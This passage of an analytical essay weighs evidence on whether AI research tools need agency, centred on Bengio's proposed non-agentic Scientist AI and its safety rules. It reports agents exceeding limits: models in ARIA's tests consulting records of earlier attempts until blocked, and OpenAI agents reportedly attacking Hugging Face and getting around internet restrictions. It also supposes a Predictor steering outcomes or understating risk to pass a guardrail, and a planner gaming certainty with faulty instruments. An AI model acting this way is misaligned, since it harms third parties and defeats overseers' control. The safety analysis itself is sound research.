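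The comparison with people matters most for judging Scientist AI, since no competent chemist chooses experiments at random. The only such comparison that quantifies the difference involved finding the best temperature for making a material. Experts needed 13 or 14 attempts and the software needed 10. With only one variable to adjust, a person with good judgment can do nearly as well as the software.

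A harder test matched software against 50 expert chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Adesiji and colleagues list no acceleration factor for this test. The result suggests that software does have an advantage over people when there are many variables, though the median of six doesn't measure that advantage.

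### Fewer experiments and more discoveries

The physical experiments also show that cutting the number of experiments needed by some factor does not increase discoveries by the same factor. One team searched for the toughest version of a small structure that it could vary in four ways. Its software matched the best result from a grid of 600 designs with one-eighteenth as many experiments. But after the same number of experiments as the reference search, its best design was only about 1.2 times as tough. The software had found a design nearly as good much sooner, which saves money.

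The factor also depends on the target. It rose from 18 to 56 when researchers compared the same two methods using the software's best result as the target. The advantage is generally largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because even random search eventually finds good recipes.

Noise is another reason for caution in medicine. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noisy measurements sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the most complex problems. Patients vary far more than batches of a material, so a laboratory that found its powder six times faster could not expect the same speedup in a clinical trial.

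None of the 33 values involved a GFlowNet, which Bengio's group would use to propose a varied set of experiments. The early test on enzyme-blocking molecules also gave no acceleration factor for laboratory work. The closest case in the review is a program that also searched for variety, among simulated gold and silver nanoparticles. It found nine of ten kinds of particle within 27 experiments, with an acceleration factor of 7.4 over random search. This result makes the proponents' expectation more plausible, but it came from a different algorithm working in a simulation.

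### Claims about new materials

In materials science, a neural network called GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms are stable. Kohli, the head of Google DeepMind's science program, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them stable enough to be potentially useful. DeepMind estimated this to be worth 800 years of scientific progress, according to Kohli.

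That estimate measures progress by the number of predictions. Kohli himself notes that researchers still have to make and test the most promising candidates. At one a day, a laboratory would need more than a thousand years to make and test all 380,000. GNoME may well save researchers a lot of searching, but we can't tell how much from the number of candidates, because most of them will never be made.

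A paper that seemed for about six months to give direct evidence of what happens when a company's scientists get such a tool used data that MIT says cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It described a large American firm where an AI tool proposed materials to more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations. Economists soon discussed the results widely.

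In May 2025, MIT disavowed the paper after an internal review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, added that nobody should rely on its findings. They said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science.

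The case removes what would have been the most relevant single result for Bengio's argument, since the paper reported a large gain in real products from a system that only made suggestions. This does not show that such tools are useless, but any forecast that used the 44 percent figure needs revising. The AlphaFold studies are a partial substitute, but they track published research and provide little evidence about what companies develop.

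### More papers on fewer topics

Even where AI helps individual scientists, science as a whole may not gain as much. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers. Physics World reports that the papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and came from six natural sciences, including biology and medicine. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that used AI, and experts checked a sample of its classifications.

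The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics studied and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

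AI alone is very unlikely to explain the threefold difference. Scientists who adopt new methods early may have more money, larger teams or more ambition. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared AlphaFold users with otherwise similar researchers and found a 2.5 percent difference in the number of papers. The two studies cover different tools and periods, but the size of the gap between their results suggests that much of the threefold difference reflects which scientists use AI.

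The narrowing also seems to conflict with the AlphaFold results, since AlphaFold drew attention to proteins that few people had studied. Neglected proteins may have gained the most because AlphaFold covered almost every known protein at once. Most AI methods need plenty of existing data, so they are easier to use on topics that are already popular. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page by the same research group, also attributes the narrowing to incentives that reward scientists for improving on what they already know.

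Scientist AI might do better in this respect. If it chose experiments by expected information gain, it would, all else being equal, favor questions whose answers it didn't know. People would still decide which of its suggestions to fund, and if journals and funders kept rewarding safe topics, laboratories could use Scientist AI to work through those topics faster.

### How far the comparison holds

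AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can make important contributions to research without goals or actions of its own. It outputs predicted atomic positions and confidence scores, much as the Predictor would output probabilities, and millions of researchers decide what to do with them.

This success is weaker evidence that a general system would work equally well. Kohli attributes it partly to the problem, which combined a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of accuracy and decades of experimental data. People had supplied all of this. Biologists had framed the question half a century earlier, and the prediction contest had been scoring answers since 1994. Journals had required scientists to deposit their structures since the 1990s. Producing those 130,000 structures again would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each.

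Other successful tools also relied on existing data. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that GNoME was trained on a government-supported database of calculated material properties, and the weather model GenCast on a long public record of the atmosphere. It thinks today's best models mostly came from the easy opportunities, and that the remaining fields will need new measurements and methods. The AI Index likewise finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields where the data were already well organized. Lung disease researchers have many patient records, but hospitals record different things in different ways, and few of those records come from experiments.

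Larger and more general models have not always performed better. According to Stanford HAI, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) outperformed one with 40 billion. This supports the suggestion by Bengio's group that narrow, specialized models may be enough for much research. Some expect general models to overtake specialized ones eventually, as they have in other areas of AI. The Institute for Progress accepts this could happen, but argues that general models will need the same scientific data.

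These tools also don't do most of what the world model is supposed to do. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without stating a theory of folding, and researchers still debate how much of the underlying physics it has captured. Finding theories has proved harder than predicting shapes. On a 239-problem test designed to separate discovering an equation from remembering it, the best systems scored 31.5 percent, according to the AI Index. Those results date from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

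Bengio's group would answer that Scientist AI is meant to depend less on large datasets, because a short theory takes little data to identify and can then generate training data. GNoME offers some support for using a known theory to generate the data. It learned to approximate the laws of quantum chemistry, which physicists already knew but could apply only slowly. Self-driving laboratories are closer to identifying a theory from little data. With four variables, their software has its greatest advantage after only about 40 to 80 experiments, far fewer than AlphaFold needed. It can learn from so few because people have already chosen the variables and the property to improve, but a researcher studying a poorly understood lung disease may not yet know which variables matter.

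## What autonomous research systems add

If research requires an AI system that acts, research agents should by now be getting results that advisory tools could not. Three of the most prominent claims for research agents come from biology, and in all three, people did the laboratory work. The agents read papers or databases and chose what to test, and one also analyzed the data. Researchers have tested agents on whole studies mainly in subjects where the experiments run on a computer, and the agents' limits are easier to see there.

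### An adviser built from agents

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal in plain language and returns hypotheses with plans for testing them. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents built on the language model Gemini. One proposes hypotheses from the literature, another criticizes them, and a third compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. Others combine and refine the winners. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps and coordinates the other agents.

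Researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. It picked 30 candidates, and cancer specialists refined the list, according to the technology site Stuff. A panel of 30 experts also assessed the proposals, as AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports. People then tested drugs on cancer cells in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) reports that the suggested drugs inhibited several lines of leukemia cells at clinically relevant concentrations. This is an early step, and the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the later journal article.

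In another test, biologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can move between bacteria end up in many different species. They had already found the answer by experiment but had not published it. Co-Scientist proposed the same answer, that these pieces use the tails of various viruses to reach more kinds of bacteria. This is good evidence that the system can propose a correct idea, but weaker evidence that it speeds up research, because the biologists could recognize the answer at once. A laboratory that didn't know the answer would have had to test it against the system's other suggestions.

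Co-Scientist is goal-directed by LawZero's definition, because its supervisor plans towards the goal that the user sets and the system can search the web along the way. It seems to fit the research cycle that Bengio's group describes, since it proposes experiments and people run them, but that only shows that people can use an agent as an adviser. Whether a system is non-agentic depends on whether it pursues goals itself, not on who acts on its output.

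The way Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses shows why the design still matters when people make the final decisions. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the usual formula, a hypothesis rated d points above another should win their debate with probability

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76 percent chance of winning a debate, which is different from the chance of being true. If all three theories of the lung drug were wrong, one of them would still win the tournament, whereas a Predictor that had also considered the right theory should give all three a low probability. Still, Gottweis and Natarajan found that higher-rated answers to a set of hard science questions were more often correct, and experts preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of other models on 11 research goals. But a tournament of debates also favors hypotheses that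 are easy to argue for, a bias similar to the kind Bengio's group wants to avoid.

Co-Scientist supports Bengio's claim that an AI can contribute useful ideas without running experiments. Critics can reply that a goal-directed search produced those ideas, and that a non-agentic system might not have found them. Researchers could test this by keeping the agents that propose hypotheses and replacing the tournament that ranks them with a Predictor. This would fit LawZero's design, which separates proposing hypotheses from evaluating them.

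### Several turns of the cycle

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also left the experiments to people but did more of the work between them. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe three rounds of experiments:

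1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells in the eye to clear away debris. It evaluated molecules that might do this, people tested ten of them, and Robin's analysis picked out one that worked.
2. Robin proposed measuring which genes that molecule affected. People ran the experiment, and Robin found increased activity in a gene that helps cells pump out fats.
3. Robin used the first results to choose more drugs. In the tests that people ran, the best was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma.

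Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. As with the leukemia drugs, nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps patients with this disease. FutureHouse's researchers say they would have struggled to reach the hypothesis without their agents. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that they also concede it is not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move AlphaGo played in 2016.

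Robin's agency probably saved little time. People had to run three rounds of experiments, and each round must have taken far longer than typing in a question or handing over a dataset. The whole project, including building Robin, took two and a half months. An advisory system could have done the same work between experiments if its hypotheses and analyses had been as good. Robin's success is therefore better evidence that current language models can propose and interpret experiments than that they need to act.

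### An enzyme system in 21 hours

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims greater independence for the company's Claude models, which it says made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic told its agents to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* adds that they narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that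 scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic's scientists then made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. They don't yet know what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the result when Anthropic announced it. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains, and Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a second protein.

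Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions whether Claude made the discovery by its own reasoning or drew partly on his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Mestre told the New York Times that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

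Outsiders can't easily settle this, because they can't inspect what went into the model. If Anthropic is right, its agents independently found something specialists had also found. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the 21-hour figure excludes part of four years of human work. Either way, if his account of his own research is accurate, people could find this system without a swarm of autonomous agents.

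The agents' speed is still impressive. If a person had spent five minutes on each of the 3,500 candidates, that stage alone would have taken about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the whole search. An adviser that waited for a person after every candidate would have lost nearly all of the time saved. But the search only read a database and changed nothing in the world, and an ordinary program could put the same question to a Predictor 3,500 times. People might not have thought to ask about repeated DNA beside the gene, however, which the agent noticed without a specific request. Critics of Scientist AI mean this sort of noticing when they say that a researcher must direct its own thoughts.

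### Good engineering and poor judgment

Computational research should suit agents best, because it doesn't involve slow lab work such as growing cells. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data going into a certain type of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and extra processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

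The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the researchers' question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not get past.

Both papers nevertheless failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial data, and settled for something weaker. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't try another, though it had 110 hours left. It argued instead that no such method could work, which its grader called "a huge leap" from a few failures.

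These results support the critics' point about repairs, since the agents fixed what broke without waiting for a person. But they count against the critics' point about judgment, because the agents tried hundreds of things and still didn't know when to give up on an idea or when to persist. Someone who checked the second study after 14 hours could have suggested a new direction with most of the time left. So people may be more useful at a few turning points in a study than in approving each repair, though Kirgis and colleagues did not test this.

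Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which accepted none of them and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. AI systems may already be better at judging research than at doing it, as Bengio's separation of proposing from judging in Scientist AI would require. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

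Other AI-written papers have passed blind review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues cite two from 2025. One was among three papers that a team submitted to a workshop. The other, which had some human help on the manuscript, passed review at a major conference on language processing. They consider this weak evidence, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

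Two studies are also a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, although that agent paced itself badly in a different way, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more of them.

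### Invented worlds and flawed simulators

ARIA tried to test whether agents could make discoveries without relying on what they had read. Its system, Albert, uses one agent to propose hypotheses, another to choose which to test and a third to run the experiment. ARIA put Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth, for up to 24 hours at a time. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships in another. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

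ARIA reports the best of three attempts and did not deduct points for false rules, so a laboratory that relied on a single attempt should expect worse results. However, scores had risen steeply over the previous six months. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of relying on new experiments, until ARIA blocked their access. Using old records is sensible in a real laboratory, but these attempts were supposed to be independent of each other.

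The heating experiments by Weston and colleagues show in more detail what an agent gains by choosing its own experiments. When the simulator lacked some of the physics, GPT-6 Astra included a weak-heating experiment in 70 percent of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 8 percent, and its answers were much worse. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus still used weak heating in only 18 percent of runs, yet its ranges contained the true value 93 percent of the time, almost as often as Astra's at its default setting. Instead, it mostly worked out which of its existing data to trust, using about 23 times as much written output as Astra.

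More reasoning about the available data thus made up for less suitable experiments, though it took considerable computing power. This is encouraging for a system that must work with whatever data people give it. The evidence is only suggestive, because Opus also chose its own experiments.

Advice alone helped less. Weston and colleagues added a paragraph describing Astra's strategy to Opus's instructions, and Opus's score improved 2.5-fold, but its ranges contained the true value only 4 percentage points more often. The advice worked best when the model only had to turn down the heat. It did not help with a hidden joint, where the model had to work out which measurements to make. A person following a Scientist AI's advice could have the same difficulty, but could also ask it further questions.

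### An agent and an adviser on the same task

None of these studies gave the same scientific task to an agent and to an equally capable system that could only advise. ARIA's second test comes closest, in which Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material with few experiments. To check for drawbacks of autonomy, ARIA's researchers also studied the problem themselves and wrote an ordinary optimizer for it. They found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting Albert write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier attempts. When it could write programs, Albert used about 35 experiments on average with GPT-5.4 and about 159 with Gemini 3.1. The Gemini version found better materials, but at one experiment a day, it would have needed about five months, compared with five weeks for the GPT-5.4 version.

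An optimizer can't propose a theory or explain a result to a researcher, so it is a poor substitute for Scientist AI. A fairer test would have the same model run the study in one condition and only answer a researcher's questions in the other. The heating tasks would suit this test well. Weston and colleagues have released a version that people can play, although they haven't yet collected human results. The test would measure how much time people add and how many mistakes they catch or cause.

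Even this would compare two uses of an agentic model. Testing Scientist AI itself would also require changing the design:

| System | Does it pursue goals? | Who runs the experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | People |
| Co-Scientist and Robin | Yes | People |
| Albert and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested | Yes | The system, on a computer |
| Scientist AI, as proposed in 2025 | No | People |

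AlphaFold and Co-Scientist differ both in whether they pursue goals and in how general they are, so comparing their achievements can't isolate the effect of agency. Isolating that effect would require a general system without goals, which nobody has built.

A comparison of speed should also count the delays that agents cause. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Such pauses delay better agents and so reduce the net advantage of using agents, although laboratories can presumably keep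 using models already released.

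## Whether closing the research loop brings agency back

In 2025, Bengio's group explained that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and any new observations back into its next query. The group said it wanted to avoid this kind of feedback, at least when people use the system in a purely non-agentic way. Normally, the system would keep no memory of earlier queries, so the same question would always get the same answer.

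The research cycle works much like that feedback, because the result of each suggested experiment goes into the next question. If a doctor types in one trial result a year, Scientist AI remains an adviser. But if a program sends the system's suggestions to a robot every few minutes and returns the results, with a log of everything tried so far, the whole arrangement has a memory, a way to act and a question it keeps working on until it finds the answer. This faster loop would benefit science more, but it may invalidate the safety case.

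Bengio's group worries that an agent hidden in the network could work out its own situation from the queries. It suggests leaving any mention of the AI out of the queries, or asking about an imaginary world in which the AI's answers have no effect. The log also makes these precautions harder to follow, because a record of the system's own suggestions describes the system's situation fairly well.

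### Planning two experiments ahead

Asking for only the single most informative experiment each time, to keep the system simple, can fail badly when an experiment is useful only in combination with another.

Suppose the lung drug is equally likely to reduce scarring or make it worse. Let T be the theory that it reduces scarring. A trial has produced clear scans, but a software fault in the scanner may have swapped the files of the treated and untreated patients. The probability of this error, Z, is also 50 percent. The researchers can compare the scans, inspect the software, or give a breathing test that is right about T 60 percent of the time.

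Comparing the scans reveals only whether exactly one of T and Z is true. If the treated patients seem to have less scarring, either the drug works and the files are in order, or the drug does harm and the fault swapped the files. These two cases are equally likely, so the comparison alone provides no information about T. Inspecting the software alone provides none either, because the fault is unrelated to the drug. Together, the comparison and the inspection settle whether T is true, which provides one bit of information. The breathing test provides 1 − H(0.6), or about 0.03 bits, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no result.

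| First step | Information about T from this step | Information about T after the best second step |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scans | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Inspect the software | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Give the breathing test | 0.03 bits | 0.06 bits |

A system that chooses each step for the information it immediately gives about T picks the breathing test, because no other option gives any. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never compares the scans. It would need about 37 breathing tests on average to become 96 percent sure, while a system that plans two steps ahead has the answer after two steps.

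The system could instead count information about Z as well as T. Comparing the scans would then provide one bit by itself, as would inspecting the software, so choosing one step at a time would work. But this can reward irrelevant measurements. If the system also counted information about which of eight technicians loaded the scanner, it would find that out first, because the answer provides three bits. To prevent this, someone has to know that the software matters to the question and the technician doesn't, and working that out already takes some planning.

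Laboratories avoid the problem in this example by routinely checking their instruments. Other useful steps are harder to list in advance. For example, a biologist may spend months growing a new cell line and learn nothing about a disease until someone runs the experiment that the cells make possible.

### Policies that plan ahead

A full plan has to specify what to do after every possible result. For five experiments with yes-or-no results, that means 31 choices. With ten experiments to choose from each time, there are 10^31 possible plans, too many to check one by one.

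Researchers can instead train a policy, a rule that takes all the results so far and returns the next experiment. Finding a good policy has the form of a reinforcement learning problem, where the results so far are the situation, the next experiment is the action, and the information gained by the end is the reward. This is awkward for Bengio's group, which blames reinforcement learning for giving AI systems goals that nobody chose.

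However, the policy doesn't have to learn by trial and error in the real world. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, trained a neural network before the first experiment began. The network then chose each experiment in milliseconds, whereas older methods repeat a heavy calculation at every stage. The network did better than other strategies on several problems. Ivanova, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design*, extended the method to subjects where researchers can simulate results but have no formula for how probable each result is. This would probably be the case for a model of a diseased lung.

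The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that such policies can be non-myopic, meaning they can choose a step that helps only later. *Active Inference with People* (2026) agrees, but warns that the method may struggle when the options are separate items, such as comparing scans or inspecting software, because its training relies on small adjustments, which are possible with something continuous like a drug's dose.

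These networks are far narrower than the agents that worry Bengio, but they are still goal-directed by his group's definition, because their training favors some series of results over others. This fits his remark to 80,000 Hours that a system for recommending experiments would be agentic. A research tool that plans well would therefore contain some agency, and its safety would depend on keeping that agency out of the Predictor.

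### What consequence invariance forbids

Consequence invariance is the rule meant to keep a Predictor from steering events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. A Predictor could learn to do something similar if its training rewarded forecasts that came true after people had acted on them.

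In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or only desired. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. One way to allow this is to train it in two stages. The Predictor first learns explanations from past data, then uses them to predict the future, and errors in those predictions cannot change the explanations.

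The paper also gives a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. Suppose a marker on a number line moves one step left or right every second, and the Predictor's released forecasts influence which way it goes. Swapping left and right in every possible future would leave the evidence from the past unchanged, so a Predictor that satisfies the rule must treat both versions alike. Any pull it exerts towards +5 therefore comes with an equal pull towards −5, so it cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

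An untrained network will almost certainly fail this test through random errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process instead. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to verify, and that they haven't fully worked out how the mathematical version of the requirement relates to the plain one.

For a laboratory, the important question is what the system may learn from experiments that it proposed. The July rules seem to have these implications:

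| Use of an experiment's result | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Stating the result as a condition in the next question | Yes |
| Adding the result to the data for a later training run | Yes |
| Adding a record that the experiment settled a dispute | Apparently yes, as a fact to explain |
| Rewarding the Predictor because its suggestion led to a discovery | No |
| Keeping the version of the Predictor whose suggestions led to the most discoveries | No |

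The system may therefore learn from its past proposals to predict which kinds of experiment tend to succeed, but its developers must not reward it when its proposals succeed.

The ban on choosing versions by their discoveries would be hard to follow. Suppose hospitals try two versions of the Predictor, and one suggests twice as many drugs that later work. An ordinary developer would keep that version. Under the July rules, LawZero would have to ignore this result, the most direct evidence of which version helps science more, and choose by other evidence, such as accuracy on data fixed in advance.

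Repeated retraining also creates a slower loop, in which this year's Predictor suggests experiments whose results train next year's. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current version gains nothing from manipulating future data, because it is trained on a fixed dataset. This seems right for any single training run. But their argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer what the Predictor does. They think this would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident. That assumption needs more scrutiny if earlier versions of the system, or a planner attached to them, chose most of the experiments.

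The rules for the planner are less clear. In February 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that training must be "myopic", which means the estimator must not be trained to do well at some later time. They hold the generator to a lower standard, so it could presumably include a policy that plans several experiments ahead, with the estimator checking the policy's proposals.

The July paper is stricter about components that learn to use tools, such as databases and simulations. Bengio and colleagues would let such a component learn only from whether a tool brought the Predictor closer to the correct posterior. This works for looking up a fact or running a calculation, but a laboratory experiment produces new data and so changes the correct posterior. On a strict reading, the rule therefore doesn't allow a component to learn which laboratory experiments to run. The paper leaves the design of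 agents that use tools to later work.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Some predictions change the outcome they predict, even if nobody has trained the system to influence the world. Suppose a laboratory asks the system how likely the inflammation theory is to gain strong support within five years. If the answer is 70 percent, the laboratory pays for the necessary experiments, and the chance is 70 percent. If the answer is 5 percent, the laboratory drops the theory, and the chance falls to 5 percent. Either answer would be accurate once given.

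The July paper states the condition for such an answer as an equation. A released probability q is consistent if

q = P(event, if the system releases q)

In the example, 0.70 and 0.05 both satisfy this. Bengio and colleagues don't want the Predictor to choose between them, since a free choice would let it influence the world. The Scaffold would choose instead, using a written rule, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. That rule would be a strange way to decide which theory of lung disease gets funding, so a research tool would need a different one that people agree on.

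Sometimes no consistent answer exists. Suppose a freezer full of samples has an 80 percent chance of failing this month, but if the system puts the risk above 50 percent, a technician will make a repair that cuts it to 10 percent. If the system answers 80 percent, the true chance becomes 10 percent, and if it answers 10 percent, the true chance stays at 80 percent. In such cases, the July design allows the Scaffold to release the number that is closest to consistent. Here that would be just under 50 percent, which is wrong by about 30 points and leaves the freezer unrepaired. It would be more useful to report both conditional answers, 80 percent without a repair and 10 percent with one.

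Fornasiere and colleagues propose using conditional questions like this in training. For each of many possible answers, the system would estimate how likely an event would be if it gave that answer, regardless of which answer it would actually give. They note that ensuring accurate estimates for these hypothetical cases is still an open problem.

Most questions about nature don't raise this difficulty. The drug's effect on the lung, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of it. The difficulty mainly affects forecasts about research, such as whether a project will produce a clear result within a year. A system that helps decide what to study next would have to make many such forecasts.

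### Agency in readable code

LawZero distinguishes implicit agency, which would be hidden in the Predictor, from explicit agency in code that people can inspect. The Scaffold may search databases, call other tools and act on what the Predictor returns. It may also consult an untrusted agent and use the Predictor as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system can then be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The Scaffold must make every choice using explicit criteria that people have audited.

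This claim is weaker than the 2025 paper's argument that research needs no agentic system. Bengio's group now allows the system to have agency as long as people can see where that agency is.

The code for a closed loop in a laboratory could be short enough for anyone to read in a minute. It could ask for 50 candidate experiments, discard those with too high a predicted risk, run the one with the most expected information per week, add the result to the next question, and stop at 95 percent certainty or when the money runs out. This loop does exactly what the group described in 2025 as a way of turning Scientist AI into an agent.

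Readable code works less well for long plans. To look two steps ahead with 50 candidates and yes-or-no results, the code would have to consider 5,000 combinations of a first experiment, its result and a second experiment. Looking five steps ahead would take about five billion. A learned policy could plan that far with much less computation during the study, but it would be a neural network that people can't read. People could still inspect the goal its developers gave it and have the Predictor assess each proposal.

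A planner may produce bad results even when people can see its goal. If engineers reward it for how certain the system becomes, it might learn to choose a faulty instrument that always gives clear readings. Bengio's group recognized this kind of danger in 2025 and suggested excluding such tricks from the experiments the system may consider. To exclude a trick, someone would have to think of it first, although training the planner only on simulated experiments would at least stop it from learning tricks from real equipment.

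### What the safety result covers

The July theorem covers the Predictor at the center of such a loop. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with a guardrail in place, raises the odds of that event by more than a set amount. The theorem then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

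P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The designers group randomly initialized Predictors by how closely their answers match the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

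Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since real errors need not be independent.

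They expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training towards dangerous Predictors. Closing the loop could do the most damage here. If a laboratory rewarded the Predictor for discoveries, the Predictor could learn to understate the risk of an experiment so that the guardrail would allow it, even though the laboratory was not rewarding harm directly. There would no longer be a good reason to expect a small C, and if C were as high as a trillion, the theorem would guarantee nothing in this example.

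The proof is short once one accepts that C has a limit. It is harder to show that C and R are small for a real system, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also leaves out several risks that matter in a laboratory. It doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, and one wrong judgment about a dangerous experiment could cause harm. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or interactions between Predictors, although the 2025 research cycle uses one instance of Scientist AI to screen another's proposals. As LawZero says in its press release, the result doesn't by itself establish that agentic systems built on the Predictor are safe.

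Small risks can also add up over a long loop. If the guardrail releases any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01, each answer can raise the odds by about 1 percent. If 1,000 answers came close to that limit and their effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, and suggest a total risk budget for all of them. With a budget of 0.1, the loop would have to stop after ten such answers, although most answers about lung tissue would presumably use far less.

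### Who chooses the next experiment

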